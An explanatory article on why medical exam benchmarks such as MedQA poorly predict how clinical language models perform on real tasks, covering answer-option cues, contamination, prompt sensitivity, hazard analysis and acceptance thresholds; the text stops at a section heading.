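# Testing a clinical language model on the task it will do, beyond medical question answering

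## Clinical language models, their tasks and the usual exam-style tests

A clinical language model is a system built on a large language model and used for a task in health care. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation, but does not guarantee that its answers are true. Predicting likely text is a different aim from getting the facts right, as Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, so an output can be plausible but unsupported.

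Developers usually adapt a general model rather than train a medical one from scratch, and Sha and colleagues describe the common methods. Further training on medical papers and clinical notes improves the model's handling of jargon and abbreviations. Fine-tuning on examples of good responses shapes how it replies. Many systems also use retrieval, in which software looks up guidelines or other approved sources for each question and passes the relevant text to the model along with the question. The finished system includes a prompt (standing instructions that the user may never see), filters that block or change some outputs, and the interface on which people read the result. The provider is the organisation that offers this system for clinical use and is responsible for the evidence behind it. It may be a manufacturer, or a health service that has built its own tool around a model it bought.

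The definition includes all of these parts because any of them can change the result. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave the model Kimi K2.5 the same 1,273 exam questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. It got 94.50% right with reasoning and 85.00% without, a difference of 121 questions. Another model, GLM-5, scored 89.71% when every failed call counted as a wrong answer and 94.97% when the software could retry. Companies that host models also update them without notice, so Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, logged the exact model identifier and time of every call.

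A score published under a model's name may not hold for a product that runs on that model. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) argue that testing should also cover the users, the local data and the institution's procedures. A provider cannot reproduce all of these in a laboratory, but it can at least test the configuration it intends to release.

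### The main jobs

Advising patients is the most common task, and much of it happens outside clinics, when people ask general chatbots about their health or search online. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found an AI-written summary at the top of 84% to 92% of health-related Google searches, depending on the type of query.

In history-taking, the system asks questions instead of answering them. It interviews the patient, before a visit or in place of one, to find out what is wrong and what else matters.

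Some systems support decisions about diagnosis and treatment. A doctor might describe a case and get a list of possible causes, or look up the evidence for a drug. OpenEvidence, a service for looking up medical evidence, reports that 40% of US physicians use it, according to Stanford HAI.

Hospitals have adopted language models fastest for drafting. An ambient scribe listens to the consultation and writes a draft note, which the clinician edits and signs. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of hospitals using the record system from Epic, the US market leader, had adopted such tools. Related tools draft replies to patients' messages or summarise long records. The drafts can contain errors that are easy to miss on a quick read. Patil and colleagues mention notes that leave out relevant negatives (symptoms the clinician asked about and the patient did not have), muddle the order of events, or contain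 details nobody mentioned.

The newest task for these models is to act inside the record system, for example by finding a result, entering an order or booking a referral. Developers call systems that do this agents. MedAgentBench, a 2025 test, includes 300 such tasks in a mock record system. The best model completed 69.7% of them, according to Stanford HAI's report. Newer models may well do better, but a system that fails three tasks in ten needs human supervision.

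### How an exam-style test works

Researchers have mostly measured models' medical ability with medical question answering. The model receives a written question, often with answer options, and a program or a grader compares its answer with a key. The best-known test is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. Its questions come from medical licensing exams and mock exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next investigation. The following question is invented but has the usual form.

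> A 58-year-old man began taking lisinopril for high blood pressure six weeks ago. For the past three weeks he has had a dry cough. He has no fever, wheeze or swelling of the face. His chest is clear on examination, a chest X-ray is normal, and his blood pressure is now well controlled. Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?
>
> A. Start amoxicillin
> B. Replace lisinopril with losartan
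> C. Add a codeine cough syrup
> D. Replace lisinopril with enalapril

The answer is B, losartan. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that often causes a dry cough. Enalapril (option D) is in the same class, so he would probably keep coughing. Losartan lowers blood pressure by a related route and rarely causes a cough. The question takes two steps to answer, first identifying lisinopril as the likely cause of the cough and then choosing a substitute from outside its class.

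The answer key is the test's reference standard, meaning the judgement that counts as correct. A system gets a point for returning the letter in the key and nothing for any other letter. Freyer and colleagues also counted refusals and unusable answers as wrong. Accuracy is the share of the 1,273 questions answered correctly. With four options, blind guessing would give about 25%, and the usual pass mark for human candidates is 60%.

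Jin and colleagues designed the test for systems that searched a set of textbooks and used the passages they found to pick an option. They had two doctors check 100 of the English questions, and the doctors found enough evidence in the textbooks to answer 88. Most current tests leave out the textbooks, so the model gets only the question and the options and has to rely on what it learned in training.

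### Scores since 2020

The best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right, not far above guessing. According to Nananukul and Kejriwal, Codex, an OpenAI model made for writing computer code, just passed with 60.2% in 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023. By January 2025, o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 96.0%, according to *MedXpertQA* (2025), a paper that introduced a harder test.

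Scores have stayed at about that level. On Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), which uses its own sample of 2,000 questions, o1 was still first in April 2026, with 96.52%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish them. The highest score from October 2026 is 96.86% (1,233 of 1,273 questions), which Freyer and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered one fewer question correctly. Weak models now pass comfortably too. The lowest score among the fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested was 67.5%.

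Some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the test. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), the paper on Google's Med-Gemini models, reports that raters checked MedQA for questions with missing information, wrong answer keys or more than one good answer. Missing images seem to explain few of the errors. When Freyer and colleagues excluded 108 questions that may have depended on an image, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose only to 96.91%. Wrong answer keys can also inflate scores, because a model gains a point when its wrong answer matches the key. Whether these flaws raise or lower scores, a provider choosing between two systems at 96% and 97% learns almost nothing from the difference.

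### Performance and safety

Performance is how well a system does its job, and safety is whether it avoids causing preventable harm. A system that is constantly wrong will eventually hurt someone, but a system that performs better can also be more dangerous, depending largely on which mistakes it makes and whether anyone catches them. Sha and colleagues single out false reassurance and omissions as errors whose consequences for patients can be out of proportion to their number.

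Besides ordinary language models, Freyer and colleagues tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing out an answer. Among the decision models, Solar Decide answered 82.64% of the MedQA questions correctly and Kev 4B answered 67.71%. Suppose a hospital used such a model for routine choices, acted without review on every answer with a probability of at least 0.90, and had a clinician check the rest.

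| | Solar Decide | Kev 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 1,273 | 1,052 | 862 |
| Answers acted on without review | 1,017 | 199 |
| Wrong answers among those | 110 (10.8%) | 6 (3.0%) |

If the exam questions were patients' cases, Solar Decide would save far more work than Kev 4B but let 110 errors through unchecked. Kev 4B would let through 6, but it would send more than a thousand cases to a clinician, which would make it close to useless. Accuracy alone favours Solar Decide and does not show how many errors would go unchecked. The number of unchecked errors is itself only a rough measure of safety, because a wrong answer could be anything from harmless to fatal.

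### Interactional settings

Results also depend on the interactional setting, meaning who exchanges information with the model, how they do so, and who acts on the result. Five settings cover nearly all the studies in this field, and the example of the man with the cough can illustrate each one.

- The model receives the full case and works alone. Someone has already established that he takes lisinopril, that his chest is clear and that his X-ray is normal, and has written it all down. Nobody acts on the answer except the person scoring it. MedQA belongs here.
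- The model questions a patient. He says that he has a cough. Whether the lisinopril comes up depends on whether the model asks about new medicines, and on whether he thinks of a blood pressure tablet as worth mentioning.
- A member of the public asks for advice. He types that he has been coughing for three weeks and wants to know if he needs antibiotics. He decides what to tell the model, when to stop, and what to do afterwards, which might be to see a doctor, to do nothing, or to stop taking his tablets.
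- A clinician reads or edits the output. The model suggests a change of drug or drafts the note of the visit, and his doctor accepts it, corrects it or ignores it. What reaches the patient is the doctor's decision, so a good suggestion can go to waste and a bad one can do no harm.
- The model acts with tools. It opens his record, finds the date of the first lisinopril prescription and prepares an order for losartan, or places the order itself if it has permission. In that case a mistake can be in the record before anyone has read it.

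A model that does well on exam questions may not do well on other medical tasks. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models on 78 medical tasks. The best of them reached an AUROC of 0.99 on MedQA, which means, roughly, that it gave a right option a higher probability than a wrong one 99 times out of 100. On emergency triage, where the task is to assign each patient a level of urgency, the best model was right in 56% of cases and triage nurses in 85%. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so the MedQA and triage results can't be compared directly, but the model's triage accuracy was 29 points below the nurses'. Models that reason in text would probably do somewhat better, but their advantage over decision models of the same family was 3 to 5 points across 32 tasks, which would still leave most of that gap.

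More complex settings require abilities that a written case never tests. According to *MedPI* (2026), a framework for testing medical conversations, a model that interviews a patient has to draw out the relevant details, cope with uncertainty and emotion, and stay coherent from one turn to the next. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a scoping review of 557 studies of models that act with tools, found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels rather than from use in the clinic.

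A single product can be used in several settings in one morning. A system might interview the man before his appointment, give his doctor a summary, and queue the new prescription once the doctor agrees. If the interview did not reveal that he takes lisinopril, the summary could report the conversation accurately and the doctor would still not know what explains the cough.

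## What question-answering scores leave out

Suppose a general practice wants a language model to answer its patients' messages, and the provider supports this with a MedQA score of 96%. Several assumptions separate that score from the claim that the model will answer patients safely:

- The model earned its marks by applying medical knowledge, and it can do the same with a case it has not met before.
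- A patient's message contains the facts needed for an answer, as an exam question does.
- A model that can pick the right option can also write a good reply.
- Patients will understand the reply and act on it sensibly.
- The mistakes that remain are rare or mild enough for the practice to accept.

Exam results give some support to the first assumption and very little to the others. For example, an exam involves no patients, so it doesn't test what they will do with the advice. In an Oxford trial, members of the public who consulted a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone.

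### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in 1955 for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to medical benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

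Their example of how psychologists check a test is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. Psychologists compare its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses (criterion validity) and check whether its questions cover the whole condition (content validity). Moran found in 1982 that the questionnaire fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression and left out agitation altogether. Psychologists also check that scores vary with depression and not with something unrelated. The equivalent checks for MedQA are whether a model's score predicts its accuracy with real patients, whether the questions resemble the cases and decisions of practice, and whether the models that rank highest on the exam are also the best at the job.

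In the modern view, which Samuel Messick set out in 1989, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. So the same MedQA result can be good evidence that a model knows pharmacology but poor evidence that it can handle a clinic's inbox.

Licensing exams support broader conclusions about people than about language models. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why. People struggle to remember all of medicine but can usually apply what they remember, so an exam tests what they find harder. Language models retain enormous amounts of text but apply it less reliably. Human candidates have also spent years seeing patients under supervision, so the exam is only part of the evidence about them.

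### The question writer has selected the facts

The question about the man with the cough mentions lisinopril in its first sentence but leaves out his old knee injury, his other tablets and his fear that he has cancer. Whoever writes such a vignette (a short written description of a patient, made up or adapted for a test) does much of the diagnostic work by choosing nearly every detail to help confirm or exclude one of the options.

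Exam questions also always have an answer. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that their MedQA questions assume the information supplied is sufficient, whereas a real record may leave a decision open. The right response may then be to question the patient or order a test. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* and found that only 3 of 18 knowledge tests had any questions with "insufficient information" as an acceptable answer.

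Alaa and colleagues compared exam questions with real records by using software to identify the medical concepts in MedQA questions and in clinical notes from a large academic medical centre. The notes contained far more concepts per case. MedQA also focused more on diagnosis and had relatively few questions about treatment.

They then tested whether a right answer on the exam predicts a right answer about a patient. For each exam question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they looked for ten doctors' notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the "Assessment and Plan" section. Seven models answered both the exam questions and the real cases from these notes. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right and 28% of the real cases. Its success on an exam question barely predicted its success on the matching real cases, where it got 29% right. For the other six models, accuracy on the real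 cases rose by 3 to 14 points when they had answered the matching exam question correctly.

These figures are rough because GPT-4 often gave no answer to a real note, and because two cases with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in difficulty. All seven models are now old, and current ones would very likely get more of the real cases right. Only repeating the experiment would show whether current models' exam results predict which real cases they get right.

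### The answer options give cues

The model only has to pick the best of four listed options. In the cough question, amoxicillin and enalapril are easy to rule out, which leaves losartan and a cough syrup. A doctor in clinic has to think of losartan without a list.

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much the answer options help models. The first is to remove all the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 questions from three sets: MedQA, the Indian entrance-exam set MedMCQA, and MedBullets, which was written for exam preparation. The models answered each question once with the options and once without. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer meant the same as the answer key.

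Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least about 24 points, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out in July 2026 and did best without the options. Google's two MedGemma models, which are specialised for medicine, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Smaller models also fell further behind larger ones from the same companies, trailing by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without.

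Lost cues probably do not explain the whole fall. Some questions hardly make sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular molar, and a model could give a true statement that is not the one in the key. In the cough example, a model might suggest valsartan, which is closely related to losartan and just as reasonable. The judge seems to have been reliable, since an outside reviewer, a vet, agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked. But even a reliable judge will mark a reasonable answer wrong if the key is too narrow to include it, so 31 points is best read as an upper estimate of what the options contributed.

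The other way is to remove only the correct option. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In the cough question, this would replace option B, which would still be correct because the antibiotic, the syrup and the enalapril are all wrong. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and the researchers tested six models on the original and altered versions of those 68.

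The two models trained to reason at length lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, and o3-mini fell from 95.59% to 79.41%. The other four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) lost between 26 and 38 points, with Llama falling from 80.88% to 42.65%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that had worked out the answer would have chosen "None of the other answers" when that answer was missing, so the drop points to pattern matching. Part of the drop may instead reflect how seldom "None of the other answers" is correct in exams. A person who had sat many exams might also hesitate to choose it, but the study had no human comparison group. The study was also small. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points.

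Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in a different set of eight models, including OpenAI's o1. They took questions the models had already answered correctly and removed the right option. All eight often chose a wrong option, even when "None of the Above" was on the list. When only the instructions mentioned that every option might be wrong, most models responded correctly less than 40% of the time.

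Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models generally did better, and most of today's leading models reason, so repeating the experiments would probably show smaller drops. The problem matters most for a system that sorts cases into fixed categories, because eventually a patient will fit none of them.

### Some questions may be in the training data

MedQA has been public since 2020 and is widely copied online, so a model may have seen a question and its answer during training, a problem researchers call contamination. The model could then answer correctly from memory. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

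Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and told it to write the question they came from. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a match for about a quarter of the questions (26.8% and 25.9%), and the weakest model did so for 9.3%. A match suggests, but does not prove, that the model has seen the question, because a good pharmacist given amoxicillin, losartan, codeine and enalapril might well guess that the question was about a cough caused by an ACE inhibitor.

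Models scored higher on questions they could reconstruct. With the answer options, they got 88.4% of those questions right, compared with 81.0% of the ones they could not reconstruct. Without the options, they got 62.9% and 48.4%. Some of the difference may arise because easy questions are easier both to answer and to guess. Models could not reconstruct between 73% and 91% of the questions, and their accuracy on these was close to their overall score. Memory of the questions therefore seems to add a few points to a multiple-choice score but not to account for most of it.

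The method could miss some contamination, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question. New questions avoid this problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend a private set of questions that researchers refresh on a schedule, with separate scores for questions published after a model's training ended. Wen and colleagues suggest building questions from a hospital's own cases, which would also reflect local patients and writing styles.

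### Small changes of wording can change the answer

An exam question has one careful wording, but patients and doctors ask the same question in many ways, and the provider's prompt adds more text around it. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested how such differences affect five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Clinics with poor internet access, or with rules against sending records outside, may have few other options.

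The test used 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each question appeared in five versions: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, one with an instruction to role-play as a doctor, and one with almost no framing. With the settings used, each model always gave the same output for the same text, so any change in the answer came from the wording. On MedQA, Phi-3 Mini gave the same answer to all five versions for only 19.5% of the questions.

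Gemma 2 was much more consistent, giving the same answer to all five versions of 63.5% of the questions. It was also less accurate, and for 77 of the 200 MedQA questions it gave the same wrong answer every time. A nurse who rephrased one of those 77 questions to check the answer would have been wrongly reassured.

The role-play instruction cut Phi-3 Mini's MedQA accuracy from 48.0% with minimal framing to 26.5%. Llama 3.2 did better on MedQA with the role-play version (47.0%) than with minimal framing (43.5%), although Hariprasad concludes that role-play prompts hurt across the board. A provider therefore has to test the prompt it will use. It is unclear how far the results extend to larger models, since all five models date from 2023 or 2024 and the test cut their answers off after ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room for reasoning.

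Larger models cope better with neutral changes. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the options, the large models mostly kept to their answers, while the small ones often did not. But all sixteen models that Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* often failed when questions were deliberately changed to mislead them. The models' median score was 86% on the ordinary MedQA questions and 80% when they were told that more than one option could be correct. An automated attacker then took questions that each model had answered correctly and altered them for up to five rounds, for example by adding a distracting story or a misleading hint. On average, 94% of the answers became wrong. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

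An attacker that can keep trying will find far more failures than ordinary use would, so the error rate in a clinic should be lower than 94%. But real messages do contain distracting stories, and patients repeat mistaken theories from relatives. A single score on clean questions does not measure how a model handles them.

### A letter is not a reply or a note

A model gets the point for the cough question by choosing B. A useful reply to the man would have to explain that his blood pressure tablet is the likely cause, tell him not to stop taking it before he has a replacement, and say that swelling of the lips or tongue needs emergency care. A model could correctly choose losartan and still leave out the warning about swelling. A multiple-choice test cannot record such an omission, meaning a needed fact, test, warning or action that is missing from the output.

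Question-answering scores also leave out skills needed for other jobs. A scribe has to decide what belongs in the note, and a system that drafts a treatment plan has to get the doses and follow-up right as well as the name of the drug. Graders can assess such outputs with a rubric, a written list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. Pan and colleagues tested their models on 192 open-ended health conversations, using rubrics written by physicians. The ranking was markedly different from the one on MedQA, and the best model, o3, scored 42%.

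More recent systems also struggle when researchers pick hard enough cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, on 32 difficult cases from real patients. Each system passed between 5 and 8. On the 11 multiple-choice cases, six of the seven scored the same, 2 out of 11, and most of the differences between systems appeared only in the free-text answers. Because the cases were chosen to be difficult, the pass rates are weak evidence about routine care, and 11 questions are too few to separate the systems well. Still, a buyer who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have had almost no basis for choosing a system.

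### An average hides the dangerous errors

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, regardless of how much harm it could do. If the practice receives 1,000 messages and 20 describe an emergency, a model that handles all 980 routine messages correctly but tells the other 20 patients to wait for an appointment scores 98%. Its errors are all under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than a case needs, and some of those patients could die. A model whose only mistakes are sending 50 people with minor complaints to a doctor sooner than necessary scores 95% but would be much safer.

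An exam score also reflects the exam's mixture of cases. Examiners choose topics to cover a curriculum, while a practice's inbox might be mostly repeat prescriptions, test results and minor symptoms. The model's 4% error rate on MedQA could become 1% or 15% with a different mixture, and the score doesn't show which.

Flaws in the test, such as wrong answer keys, may also account for part of that 4%. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's larger set of 3,076 questions, which included one more benchmark, all twelve models missed the same 107. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 check the keys, and it classified 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. However, models can make the same mistake, and no clinician determined which answers were correct.

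### How well scores predict other results

If exam scores closely predicted clinical performance, the weaknesses described so far would matter less, because a provider could use the exam as a rough but dependable proxy. Kim and Yoon (2025) looked for such a link in *Questioning Our Questions*. They drew on 168 published studies for 702 evaluations of 85 models on tasks they classed as clinical. For each task, they compared how the models ranked with how the same models ranked on MedQA and other benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

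MedQA scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with performance on these tasks, the highest of the 15 benchmarks compared. The correlation varied widely by type of task.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
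| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 |

This table could give some reassurance to the provider of a diagnostic aid, but very little to one whose product summarises records, because picking information out of text is central to summarising and has the weakest link with MedQA scores.

Even the higher figures need discounting. About two-thirds of the "clinical" evaluations were themselves multiple-choice tests, so the analysis often compares one exam with another. The correlation was 0.76 for tasks drawn from specialist board exams and 0.54 for those based on vignettes. Kim and Yoon used statistical estimates for the roughly 42% of medical benchmark scores that were missing. Tasks included fewer than four models on average, more than half of the evaluations were of OpenAI's GPT models, and reasoning models were too new to be included.

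GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, almost as high as MedQA's, which suggests that MedQA scores reflect general ability. Strong general models tend to beat weak ones at everything, including medicine and arithmetic, and this is enough to produce a moderate correlation when the models range from very weak to very strong. Such a correlation is much less help in choosing between two leading models whose scores differ by a point.

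The evidence from Gong and colleagues looks more dramatic. They sorted their 39 benchmarks into 21 tests of knowledge, 15 of practice and 3 that mix the two. They report that leading models score 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests of practice. They call this difference a knowledge-practice gap and conclude that exam results are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

The conclusion may well be right, but the two ranges cannot meaningfully be subtracted from each other, because they come from different models and mix accuracy with points on a rubric and shares of tasks completed. The bottom of the practice range is a score of 45.82% on DiagnosisArena, a set of hard cases from medical journals on which practising physicians averaged about 20%, so the low score reflects the difficulty of the cases more than any inability to practise. The review's detailed table lists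 GPT-4's MedQA score as 78.6%, which is outside the range the review gives for knowledge tests. Gong and colleagues themselves have low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment is better evidence on this point, although it is narrower. They gave the same models the same questions and changed only the answer options, so harder cases or weaker models cannot explain the 31-point fall.

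### What a score can support

Exam tests have advantages. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $61 to run all twelve models through 3,076 multiple-choice questions. Scoring needs no clinician, and only the answer key is open to dispute. A provider can repeat the test within hours whenever the company that hosts the model updates it, and an unexpected drop in the score is a good reason to stop and investigate. Wen and colleagues criticize such tests but still regard them as one of the best ways to get a quick general sense of a model's ability.

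Question-answering scores are most convincing when a model fails. A model that passes may still be unable to find the facts, manage without options or write a safe reply. But if a model often fails to pick the right drug from a list of four when it has all the relevant facts, it is unlikely to suggest the drug unaided in a muddled conversation. Llama 3.1 8B got 67.5% of MedQA questions right, which is above the human pass mark, yet a provider could reasonably reject it for diagnostic work on that score alone. A poor score is less convincing mainly when the model produces the right answer in the wrong format, or when the job, such as transcription, needs little medical reasoning.

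A provider can also make the test more informative with little extra effort by shuffling the options, withholding them, including questions with no right option, and wording each question in several ways, all within the prompt that the product will use. Nananukul and Kejriwal would keep the existing benchmarks if graders accepted more than one defensible answer and gave the model's reasoning as much weight as its final choice. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records, which would never have to leave the hospital, and publish how well each benchmark predicts local results.

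A score of 96% means roughly that, on a given date and with a given prompt, the model chose the answer marked correct for 96% of a set of US licensing exam questions when it had the complete case and four options. That is good evidence of broad textbook knowledge and justifies putting the model on a shortlist, but it is not an estimate of the model's error rate on the practice's patient messages.

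## Stating the task, the risk and the evidence it calls for

A provider has to decide what the system will do with patients' messages and what counts as an error before it can estimate an error rate. Both decisions start from the intended use, which is the provider's statement of what the system is for, who it is for and how it will be supervised. Many such statements are too vague to test. For example, no test result could disprove a provider's claim that its assistant "helps patients make informed choices".

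### From intended use to a testable claim

An invented example shows what a more precise statement includes. A clinic adds an assistant to its patient portal, the website where patients read their test results and write to staff. When an adult patient describes a new health problem, the assistant asks questions and then advises them to seek emergency care, book a visit or stay home. It handles 10,000 conversations a year, and in 500 of them (5%) the patient has an emergency.

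The provider has to settle eight things before anyone can test the assistant.

| Part of the claim | Portal assistant |
|---|---|
| Input | Typed messages in English about a new symptom, plus the diagnoses and medicines in the patient's record |
| Output | One of three levels of urgency, with a reason and the warning signs that should change the plan |
| User | Registered patients aged 18 or over, writing about themselves |
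| Setting | At home, at any hour, on a phone or computer |
| Supervision | No clinician reads the advice before the patient does |
| Comparator | The clinic's nurse phone line by day, and the patient's own judgement at night |
| Foreseeable harms | Late treatment in an emergency, and needless trips to an emergency department |
| Acceptance thresholds | Under-triage in at most 2% of emergencies, and at most 10% of other patients sent to emergency care |

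Each entry limits what the results will cover. If the clinic later lets patients write in Spanish or attach photos, it will need new tests for those inputs. "Emergency" also needs a definition clear enough that two doctors reading the same conversation would usually agree, such as a condition in which waiting until the next day carries a substantial risk of death or lasting injury. The thresholds here cover only emergencies. A full version would also limit how often the assistant tells patients who need a visit to stay home.

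The comparator is what the provider measures the system against, and the choice of comparator can determine whether a result is good or bad. Suppose the nurses on the phone line under-triage 3% of emergencies, while patients who decide alone under-triage 15% of their own. An assistant that under-triages 8% would be an improvement for someone with chest pain at night who would otherwise decide alone. During the day, it would do harm if patients used it instead of the phone line to avoid waiting on hold. So the provider needs to find out which care the assistant will replace.

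### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could hurt someone and estimates how severe and how probable each harm is. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the two. The clinic's list might begin like this.

| What goes wrong | Possible harm | What makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells a patient with an emergency to book a visit or stay home | Death or permanent injury | Vague symptoms, or a key symptom that the patient mentions late |
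| The assistant sends a patient with a minor problem to an emergency department | A long wait, a bill, unnecessary tests | Instructions that make the model too cautious |
| The advice is right but the patient misunderstands it | Death or permanent injury | Long replies, medical jargon |
| A parent uses the portal to ask about a baby | Death or permanent injury | Families that share one account |

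Risk depends on the probability of harm, which is lower than the probability of an error. If the assistant under-triages 2% of the 500 emergencies, 10 patients a year get dangerous advice. Some will ignore it, and others will get worse but call an ambulance in time. If one in five is seriously harmed, that is two patients a year. The provider can lower that number by improving the model, so that fewer patients get bad advice, or by making every reply list the symptoms that need emergency care immediately, so that more of the patients who get bad advice still get help in time.

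Over-triage does much less harm per case but is far more common. If the assistant sends 10% of the other 9,500 patients to emergency care, that makes 950 unnecessary trips a year. Together with the 490 emergencies it catches, it sends 1,440 people, of whom only about a third need to go. Each unnecessary trip takes up an evening and may bring a large bill, and 950 of them could slow care for people who are really ill. Patients may also stop trusting the assistant if two out of three of its emergency referrals are unnecessary.

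Early estimates of probability are mostly guesses, but severity is easier to judge in advance. A team can therefore use severity to decide what to test first, then replace its guesses with measured rates. The list also shows which cases the tests must include. The message from the parent with a sick baby is outside the intended use, but the clinic can foresee it, so a test should check that the assistant recognises it and directs the parent to suitable help.

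### Why thresholds come first

An acceptance threshold is the worst result with which the provider would still release the system. The provider should write it down before seeing any results, because almost any result looks defensible afterwards. Suppose the clinic had been willing to accept 10 under-triaged emergencies a year, but the assistant under-triaged 4% of emergencies, or 20 patients a year. Someone could still defend that result by correctly pointing out that 4% is close to the nurses' 3% and far better than the 15% for patients deciding alone.

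The assistant needs at least two thresholds because it could trivially meet either one alone. If it sent everyone to emergency care, it would never under-triage, but 9,500 people a year would go there unnecessarily. If it never recommended emergency care, it would send nobody there unnecessarily but would miss all 500 emergencies.

The numbers themselves have to come from somewhere. In this example the clinic set 2% for under-triage, slightly stricter than its nurses' record, because a nurse who has second thoughts can ring the patient back. It set 10% for over-triage after asking the local emergency department how many extra visitors it could absorb, since 950 a year is between two and three a day. Other clinics could reasonably choose differently. With these choices made, the intended use becomes a claim that can fail:

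> When registered adults describe a new symptom in English through the portal, and no clinician reads the advice first, the assistant under-triages at most 2% of emergencies and sends at most 10% of other patients to emergency care.

### Levels of autonomy

The evidence a system needs also depends on what the provider lets it do. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, October 2025) sorts medical systems into four levels and matches each with the qualities that tests should measure.

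| Level | Example | What tests should measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | "What is MRI?" | Accuracy, completeness and readability |
| L1, transform and combine information | Extract the medication list from a discharge note | Correct and complete extraction, with each statement traceable to its source |
| L2, support decisions | Given this summary, is an MRI appropriate? | Consistent reasoning, confidence that matches accuracy, willingness to defer, and rates of unsafe advice |
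| L3, act under supervision | Gather earlier results, draft an order and queue it for a clinician's approval | Completion of the whole task, correct use of each tool, and a record of who approved what |

The problems accumulate from level to level, so an L3 agent can still invent facts, as an L0 system does. Ye and colleagues place exam questions at the lowest levels, L0 and L1, as checks of factual knowledge.

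For higher levels, they prefer a system that answers few cases very reliably to one that answers most cases fairly well. They compare 99% accuracy on 20% of a task with 80% accuracy on 80% of it. In the clinic's 10,000 conversations, the first system would make 20 mistakes and pass 8,000 conversations to staff, while the second would make 1,600 mistakes and pass on 2,000. The first is clearly safer if the clinic has enough staff to handle the conversations it passes on. If it doesn't, many of those patients will wait or give up, and the comparison has to include what happens to them.

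The portal assistant fits the scheme awkwardly. Its advice is specific to the patient, which makes it L2, but Ye and colleagues assume that a clinician reviews an L2 recommendation and decides, whereas in the portal the patient decides. The levels also rank systems by what they may do, with little attention to the harm a mistake would cause. An L0 page that leaves out a symptom of stroke could be more dangerous than an L3 agent that books the wrong appointment.

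### The FDA's risk grid

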